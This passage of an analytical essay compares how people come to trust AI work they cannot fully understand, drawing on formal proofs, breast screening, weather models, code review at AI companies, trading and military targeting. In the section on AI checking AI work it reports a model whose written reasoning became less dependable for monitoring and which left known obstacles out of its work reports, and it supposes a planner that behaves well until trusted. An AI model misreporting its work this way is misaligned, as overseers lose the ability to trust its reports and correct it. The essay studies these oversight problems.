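James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was 98 or 99% confident in Alpöge's proof, Hindustan Times reports, but he added that mathematicians had really wanted to know *why* the hypothesis was true. Almost nobody had doubted it, and many results already assumed it. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

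Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft explaining some of the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to the same report. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

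The institute can wait because nothing urgent depends on the prize. Physicists have been less patient with a related result. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that particle physicists use every day is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. A careful grid operator might do something fairly similar, with experts checking the statement and a machine checking the rest. But the operator would have to write its own problem statement, whereas the physicists had an official one to compare with the code.

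Some of the people who know Lean best also worry about haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The Riemann statement was easy to trust because experts had examined Mathlib's definitions before anyone had a proof to promote.

### Breast screening

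Doctors rely on trials of the kind London favoured because medicine has no proof checker. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women in Sweden's national breast screening programme to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the AI arm, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, software sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and helped the radiologists with their decisions.

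| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Using AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the increase in detection narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052) in the first safety analysis, of 80,033 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a 29% increase for all the women in the trial, with a plausible range of 9% to 51%.

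The second row of the table matters more than the first because cancers that appear between screenings may have been missed at the last one, and they tend to be more dangerous. There were 12% fewer of these cancers with AI support, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more, according to the trial's report in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

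For every 1,000 women, AI support found about 1.4 more cancers at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra detections must therefore be cancers that would have appeared later or never caused symptoms. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that finding them is mostly a benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next rounds of screening will help test this, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

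Other studies examined how much of the reading humans need to do. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist working with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did AI alone. In Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each X-ray, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines these two results with MASAI's but advises against using the combined figure, because the studies addressed different questions.

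A radiologist can look at the spot the software marked, and a biopsy can usually settle whether it is cancer, without anyone explaining how the software arrived at its score. Understanding a treatment can take much longer than testing it. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and researchers identified its main mechanism in 1971. The software's trial, which began in 2021, still took until 2026 to report on cancers diagnosed between screenings. It also measured averages over independent cases. If the software missed a rare type of cancer, the harm would be limited to the women who had it, and doctors could withdraw the software once they noticed. A fault in a national grid plan could affect the whole country at once.

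### Doctors who get used to AI

Randomised trials have also found benefits from AI in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on a live video of the bowel. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published evidence of a possible harm in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for some colonoscopies, and compared those done *without* it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

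In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. This is a large fall of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn. If AI caused it, experienced doctors lost part of a valuable skill within months.

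The study cannot establish that AI was the cause, because it only compared two periods. The patients may have differed in ways that adjustment did not capture. The clinics were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, against 795 in the first, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the first. AI generally raises detection in trials, so something else may have changed between the periods, though a loss of skill could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

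A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it. Until then, the Polish result is a reasonable warning that doctors' skills may decline as Bainbridge predicted plant operators' would, but it is weak evidence of how much.

Clinics could discover the problem because they routinely count adenomas, and they could respond by having doctors do some colonoscopies without AI. A grid operator has no similar count of how many bad plans its engineers would have caught, so it would have to create one, for example by inserting faults into old plans. Without such tests, the first evidence that the engineers' skills had declined might be a bad plan that nobody stopped.

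### Weather forecasts

A conventional weather forecast uses equations that people wrote to describe how air, heat and moisture behave. A machine-learned forecast comes from a neural network trained on past weather. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then repeats the process from each new prediction until it reaches ten days or more. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that Remi Lam and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023, learned from 39 years of records. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the best conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

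That conventional system belonged to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which began running its own learned model operationally in February 2025. In July it added a version that forecasts a range of possible outcomes. The centre runs both learned models alongside its conventional one, so forecasters can compare the results and still have a forecast if one model fails.

People can check weather forecasts without understanding how they were produced, because each day's forecasts are soon scored against measurements from around the world. With four forecasts a day, or 1,460 a year, a general decline in quality would become obvious within weeks. The scores are also easy to interpret because a forecast doesn't affect the weather. A grid plan, by contrast, changes the network, so nobody can observe how the old network would have performed.

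Meteorologists began investigating what the networks had learned almost as soon as the networks appeared. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave one network artificial situations absent from its training data, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics. Its forecasts resembled what physical theory predicts. Lumbroso recommends this kind of test, which does not require reading the network's calculations but does require a good theory to compare the results with. Meteorologists had such a theory before the networks existed, and they still use physics-based models to turn scattered measurements into the starting point that a network's forecast needs.

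Rare events are the main weakness. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from a network's training data. Given the conditions that led to category 5 storms, the network predicted much weaker ones. It could not extrapolate from the weaker cyclones it had trained on. Category 5 storms are too rare to affect a model's average score much. An operator who judged a planner by its ordinary results could miss the same kind of fault, and might have no conventional planner running alongside for comparison.

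### How a grid plan differs

| | How soon people learn the result | Cost of one failure | Certificate | Could the system gain by deceiving people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Hours | A lost game | No, but the rules settle who won | Very little |
| Mathematics | About a day for the Riemann proof, years without formal proof | A false result that others may build on | Yes, for the exact statement | Yes, if a false proof could pass the checker |
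| Breast screening | Weeks for a suspected cancer, up to about two years for a missed one | A late diagnosis for one woman | No, but a biopsy can confirm a finding | Very little |
| Weather | Hours to days | Usually small, sometimes many deaths | No | Very little |
| National grid plan | Years, perhaps decades | A national blackout | Only for properties people can state exactly | Possibly, if people's approval decides its score |

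In the four fields, people did well without an explanation when at least one of the first three columns was in their favour. A mathematician can use a proof she doesn't understand because a checker has certified it, and a forecaster can use an opaque model because he can check its predictions against the next day's weather. The grid plan has these advantages only for the properties that engineers can state exactly. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* similarly distinguishes mathematics from experimental science, which has no formal proofs and has to rely on careful statistics and randomised experiments. It suggests letting AI systems explore public data and then testing their conclusions on data they have not seen. The grid operator could withhold the records of ten difficult winters from the planner and use them only to test the finished plan.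 This would catch a plan that worked only for the winters the planner had studied, but not one that would fail under conditions that have not yet occurred in any winter.

The last column shows why these records are limited as evidence about trust. A weather model has no incentive to be accurate for years and then wrong on the day of a great storm, and an X-ray program has none to behave differently once a trial ends. Good results in these fields are therefore evidence that the systems are competent, but much weaker evidence about a planner that might behave well only until it is given an important enough job. Mathematics is the exception, because the checkers of the Riemann proof would have rejected an invalid argument whether or not its author was honest.

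The operator can make its plan more like the safer cases, for instance by keeping the old equipment running until the new equipment has worked through a winter. That would make the new grid more expensive, and crews could not disconnect the substation at step 17,000 until somebody had shown that the network could run without it.

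## Records from software teams and AI companies

Programmers can usually test AI-written work within minutes and undo it if it fails, which a grid operator cannot do with a rebuilt network. Even so, human review is probably under more strain in software than in any other field. Bodkin and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, which people are supposed to review.

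People can fail to check an AI's work for two reasons. There may be too much to read, even though a qualified person with enough time could understand any part of it, or the work may be too hard to understand, however long the reader has. More reviewers, a slower pace or a random sample would help with volume but would do little about difficulty. The grid operator's forty engineers could read all 40,000 steps in a month, so their problem is mostly difficulty. If a new plan arrived every hour, they would have both problems. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand.

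### Ten million tokens a second

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 AI agents doing research, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, for a total of 10 million tokens a second. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read one second's output. A thousand full-time readers would need about 21 years to read one day's output, and keeping up would take about 7.6 million full-time readers.

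The conclusion holds even under less generous assumptions about speed. If each agent produced only 50 tokens a second and was idle half the time, keeping up would still take about 190,000 readers. Lermen expects the gap to grow, because the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If the number of agents grew at the same rate, their output would increase about a hundredfold in four years.

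However, nobody needs to read every token. Much of what an agent writes is working notes and failed attempts, and managers don't read everything their employees jot down either. People mainly need to check the results they will use.

Lermen expects them to rely on summaries. For a thousand people to read everything, the summaries would have to be roughly one ten-thousandth as long as the original. At that rate, the grid plan's 40,000 steps would shrink to four, and the summary would probably omit the step that disconnects a substation for nine weeks. The reader would have to trust the system that chose the four steps. The amount of material can therefore force people to defer even when they could easily have understood each step.

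In Lermen's scenario, ten agents run day and night for every human reader, which comes to 30 eight-hour workdays of agent time per person per day. OpenAI's researchers each ran about a fifth of that in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). They ran the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May.

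### Code review in open-source projects

Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the change is merged. Bodkin and colleagues used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to compare reviews in early 2024 with reviews from late 2025 to June 2026. They studied 224 organisations with AI projects, covering 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. By the end of that period, they could detect AI use in 17% of changes. The true share is probably higher, since many programmers leave no trace of the tools they use.

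Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI throughout the period. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate for these changes and to 36% for AI-assisted ones.

Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the comment rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. This rough comparison suggests that reviewers paid as much attention as before but spread it over more code, so volume was the main problem.

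The decline in comments could have other explanations. AI-written code may contain fewer of the small slips that used to attract comments, and automated reviewers may catch some of the rest before a person looks. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline only suggests reduced attention. They propose having auditors question developers about work they have approved, which would test understanding more directly than counting comments.

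AI-assisted changes were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. But this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, instead of each change. Suppose nine people submit ten AI-assisted changes each and colleagues review 80% of them, while a tenth person submits 90 and colleagues review 60%. Colleagues review 70% of all the changes, but the average rate for the ten contributors is 78%. The gap may therefore reflect who submits the most AI-assisted code, so it is weak evidence that reviewers are generally more lenient towards such code. This is only partly reassuring, because the most prolific contributors write much of the code that people use.

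The study identified 42 accounts that used automation tools to submit changes and had at least 300 merged in one quarter. Early in 2024, people reviewed about half of the changes from these accounts. The share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. People wrote comments in the code on 3% to 7% of these changes, compared with 20% to 26% of everyone else's.

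Another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found much less review. Nobody except the author reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged changes that people had written with AI. Projects also accepted AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little or no responsibility for the code than when they came from core members. For changes written without AI, those contributors waited longer than core members. The two studies sampled different projects, so neither figure should be taken as typical of all software.

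### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | End of the study |
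|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person commented on | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also tripled, roughly nine times as many went without any human review.

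Volume again seems to have been the cause. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, but a programmer can still read and usually understand 61 lines. Reviewers apparently had time to read only a fixed amount of code carefully, and AI tools took over reviewing most of the rest.

After comparing each developer with coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to AI use, though the exact figure is considerably uncertain. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment, so the researchers think the gains are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools.

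### What flat revert rates can show

As human review declined at the company, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of all changes, and fixes after merging stayed flat. Both should have risen if lighter review had let through a lot of code that broke immediately, so He and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also suggests that automated review, a form of checking without human comprehension, can work well enough for ordinary faults.

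But the number of reverts can rise even as their share of changes falls. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many changes. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier level. Some of these fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for, and others may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, but the study couldn't distinguish between them.

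Someone also has to notice a fault before a team can revert the change that caused it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, but the share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, only a few months before the data end.

Rare but serious faults hardly affect the revert rate. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month and reverts 100 of them, and weaker review lets through five additional serious faults, one of which might expose every customer's data. Even if somebody noticed and reverted all five within the month, the count would rise only from 100 to 105, and random variation could easily move it by ten in either direction.

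### What AI companies report

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It predicted that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. The problem is the volume of code, and a company that keeps reviewing all of it will develop its models more slowly than competitors that don't.

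Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research and development is done by AI systems. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. A system leads when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the index partly depends on AI systems' judgments of their own contribution.

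In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

In November, the company published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Infobae reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better models probably don't account for the whole rise.

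Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Agents may therefore be replacing people in monitoring the work sooner than in doing it. A 79% success rate would be good for an assistant, but worrying if no person were also monitoring, because the agents would still fail at about one monitoring task in five.

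Neither company reports how well its staff understand what the agents produce. The closest measure is the share of tasks that need intervention, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it combines two kinds of intervention. An engineer may step in because she has read the code and found a mistake, or she may just tell the agent to try again because a test failed.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The question was hypothetical, but the answer gives a rough idea of how much a company would lose if it stopped using agents until people could follow everything they did. The loss would be large even though these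 agents usually need help with longer tasks.

### Staff who no longer read the code

In January 2026, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote, "I don't write code anymore" (thezvi, *AI #153*). In another post, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, roon wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the first, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. A generation or so earlier, "people were reading the code".

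The same paper quotes Daniel Selsam, also of OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by AI models. He added that he barely looked at raw code. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described the steps organisations take in adopting AI. He placed Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". At step 3, AI tools review the work automatically and people get involved only when something unusual happens. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither step includes any test of whether people understand the result.

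Only a handful of people made these remarks, and people are more likely to repeat a startling remark than a dull one. We can't infer from these remarks how common the experience is or how often unread code has caused harm. People can also stop reading code without losing control of it. Most programmers stopped reading machine code decades ago because compilers, the programs that produce it, follow fixed rules and have a long record of reliability. But an agent given a short request in English has to decide many things the request leaves open, and the person who made the request may never learn what it decided.

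Selsam worries about losing the *ability* to take ownership, which is a more serious problem than lacking the time. Someone who is too busy to read this month's code will find next month's harder to follow, because it builds on parts she has never seen. A large volume of code can therefore become hard to understand, even if a well-prepared expert could understand everything the AI systems write.

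There are hints of this at OpenAI. Staff throughout the company can now use AI to build software that depends on the company's shared data systems. When that software fails, Tang's infrastructure team has to deal with it. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," Tang said in an interview with Every. In September, OpenAI also reported that researchers were asking fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help. One team had ended its sessions for colleagues who were stuck. The agents presumably answer many of these questions well. But colleagues who answer questions also learn how other people's systems work and where they fail, and they may learn less if agents take over.

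### AI systems that check AI work

Companies have responded to the volume of code partly by having AI systems review it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the amount of code "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight". In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that an OpenAI model reviewed every internal pull request and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. After OpenAI first began using such a reviewer internally, people were upset when it broke, according to Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*.

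A positive reaction is evidence that a comment was useful, but it gives no information about the faults the reviewer missed. The reviewer and the code-writing system are also part of the same Codex model, so they may miss the same faults, as Christiano warned. In the talk, Trębacz also identifies over-reliance by developers as a risk.

AI systems have begun to do alignment research too. Lermen describes a 2026 report on agents at Anthropic that proposed and tested ideas for training a strong model with a weaker one, the problem Burns and colleagues studied. This problem is convenient to automate because researchers who know the right answers can score the strong model and see whether an idea worked, without understanding how the agents came up with it.

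Lermen argues that most alignment research has no such score, because nobody has a good measure of whether a system is honest or would accept correction. If so, automation will speed up work on making AI more capable more than work on making it safe. The lack of a good measure would also make it harder to delegate oversight. People who can't judge an AI system's plans might rely on a safety method that other AI systems invented, but they would still need a way to judge that method.

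People can cope with all this output by reading the reasoning that many models write before they act, or by having a second model search it for signs of trouble. This is often much easier than working out a system's intentions from its finished code. But Lermen notes that models don't always reason in this text, and that some researchers are developing models that reason without words.

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its latest model's written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring, and that the model more often left known obstacles out of its work reports. People who rely on these reports because they can't read the work itself would be unlikely to notice what was missing.

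### Work that people can still judge

In other cases, people have easily seen that AI-written work was inadequate. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down the questions their papers answered. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the same questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation.

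The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. They stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. Their automated reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed. The models have improved since the study appeared in July.

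The reviewers were unusually well prepared because each had already spent months on the same question, and they were judging work worse than their own. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can recognise inadequate AI research, but it gives little reason to think they could check research much better than theirs.

Even here, the volume of logs was a problem. The team spent more than a hundred hours analysing logs from two runs of up to six days each, or about 20 minutes of analysis for every hour the agents worked. At that rate, an OpenAI researcher whose agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day would need about 16 hours to review a day's output. An ordinary review needn't be this thorough, but a search for deliberate sabotage might need to be more so.

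Sometimes people can avoid most of this reading by comparing a new program's output with an old one's. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a project that rebuilt STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that biologists use to find where fragments of genetic material belong in a genome. The team ran both versions on 10,000 fragments from yeast and got identical results more than 99.8% of the time.

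The comparison was good evidence that the new version worked like the old one, but not that the old one was right. Across the eight projects in the article, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. The grid operator could use the same method to check new software for an existing control room, but not a new design for the whole network, because there would be no old version whose results it should match.

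OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI agents at judging code, data and scientific writing, and at choosing which ideas to test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. Some researchers called the worst of it "AI slop". According to OpenAI's September report, people also set the company's research priorities, decide which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

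People therefore still make the most important decisions, although they can do so without understanding the work behind them. In March, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quoted Jakub Pachocki saying he would not let an AI system "take the reins and design the whole thing". For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and safety credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

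These are people's own accounts of who thought of what, and people may give themselves too much credit. One of the researchers said he still had a better sense of which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last. If it doesn't last, OpenAI's staff may have to choose between research ideas they can no longer judge for themselves.

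## Whether competitors have waited: financial markets, armed forces and AI companies

OpenAI's researchers would be acting on ideas they could no longer judge. Traders, soldiers and drug companies have faced similar decisions about whether to act on something before they could explain it, often while a rival or an enemy was in a hurry. Some of them waited a long time, so competition does not always make waiting untenable. The chemicals firm's calculation suggests a reason, which is that the harm from a delay depends heavily on whether rivals have to wait too.

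### Trading signals that nobody could explain

Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, trades on patterns that computers find in market data. Its Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Zuckerman writes that by 1997, more than half of the trading signals the staff were discovering were ones they could not fully explain. The staff traded on these signals anyway if the statistics were strong enough, and rejected only the most absurd.

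The danger was that a pattern might be a coincidence. If a computer tests 10,000 meaningless patterns and keeps any that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, it will keep about 100 of them. Renaissance therefore often traded on a strange signal before understanding it, but with only a little money at first, while its researchers looked for the cause. They frequently found one later.

Trading with small stakes was a good check because the fund traded so often. Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, told a friend that it was right 50.75% of the time. If we take that literally and treat the trades as equal, independent bets, the fund would have had about a 7% chance of being behind after 10,000 trades and almost no chance after a million.

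The lack of an explanation also protected the profits. Mercer told Sebastian Mallaby, for the book *More Money Than God* (2010), that signals the firm had traded for fifteen years made no sense, and that someone else would have found them if they had. Signals that did become public provide some evidence for this. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 predictors of stock returns from academic papers and found that returns were 58% lower after publication. Part of that fall was probably because luck had raised the original returns, since returns were already 26% lower in the period between the original data and publication. But investors do seem to copy what they can read about, and most of Renaissance's rivals would not trade on a pattern they couldn't explain.

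This is mixed evidence for the competition argument. Renaissance profited greatly by not waiting, but its more cautious rivals survived. Its Medallion fund stayed at around $10 billion because larger trades would have moved prices against it, so it could not have taken over the market. Since few rivals wanted the strange signals, Renaissance also had less reason to rush.

The people who accepted the signals also had their own money at stake, because by the mid-2000s current and former staff owned almost all of the fund. In August 2007, many computer-driven funds suddenly lost money at the same time. Simons did not know what had gone wrong, and he had the fund cut its positions even though colleagues wanted to trust the model. Some staff complained afterwards that the fund would have made more if he had left the system alone.

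Being able to explain a trade does not protect a fund if the bet is too large. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management, two of them Nobel laureates in economics, could explain their trades in detail. But the fund had borrowed so heavily that other people bore much of the risk. It lost about $4.6 billion in 1998, and fourteen financial firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

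### A pause of five seconds

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. The two US market regulators published their account of this "flash crash" nearly five months later. They traced it to a fund company whose program was selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures (contracts on the future level of the market). The program's selling rate depended on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

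At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's computers stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. Nobody understood the crash at that moment, and people still disagree about it. Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed is uncertain.

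The futures exchange paused only its own market. Individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved strangely. This was prudent for each firm, but as they separately stopped trading, fewer buyers remained and the crash got worse.

Regulators responded with halts that apply to everyone. Under the current American rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. Such falls halted trading four times in March 2020. A trader loses nothing to competitors during a halt because they can't trade either.

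A shared halt can still be badly designed. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. As prices neared the first limit, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that night, after it had been in force for four trading days.

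### Targets that a machine recommends

Soldiers may have good reason to act before they understand a warning. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. The inquiry found that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

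In the case with the shortest reported review time, the reviewers faced no such danger. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The sources said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man.

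The army denied using AI to identify militants, called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure therefore remains an allegation, but the volume of recommendations is better established. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that a target-finding system had produced 100 targets a day in an earlier conflict, compared with about 50 a year in the past.

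If the officers' account is accurate, competition explains little of the haste. Hamas had no comparable system that was about to overtake Israel's. The officers described pressure from their superiors for more targets, while Palestinians bore the risk of a mistake. The chemicals firm behaved the same way when it had no rival and would pay for only 2% of the damage.

American forces want similar speed. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes an army corps that hoped to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. With AI-supported software, about 20 people were doing work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people shared the 1,000 decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That figure is calculated from the corps' goal, not measured from actual reviews, and many of the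 decisions would presumably be to reject a target.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not set a minimum time for review or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive mainly makes the armed forces wait while a weapon is tested, which happens before anyone has to decide about a target.

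In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department in a strategy memo to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Suppliers can still resist, as Anthropic did in February when it refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but its competitors seemed unwilling to do the same, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

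Nuclear weapons are the main exception to competitors' hurry to use AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of verification. It was probably easy to agree on, because neither country would gain much from letting a machine start a nuclear war. It also doesn't prevent a machine from advising the human, who might have ten minutes or less to decide.

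In September 1983, a warning system reported five American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He couldn't explain the error at the time, but he understood enough about nuclear strategy to doubt the warning.

### Drug companies wait for results

Drug companies compete fiercely and still wait years to sell a new drug. Since 1962, American law has required them to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works before they can sell it, so a company that skips the trials cannot take the American market from one that runs them. Congress passed the law after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States.

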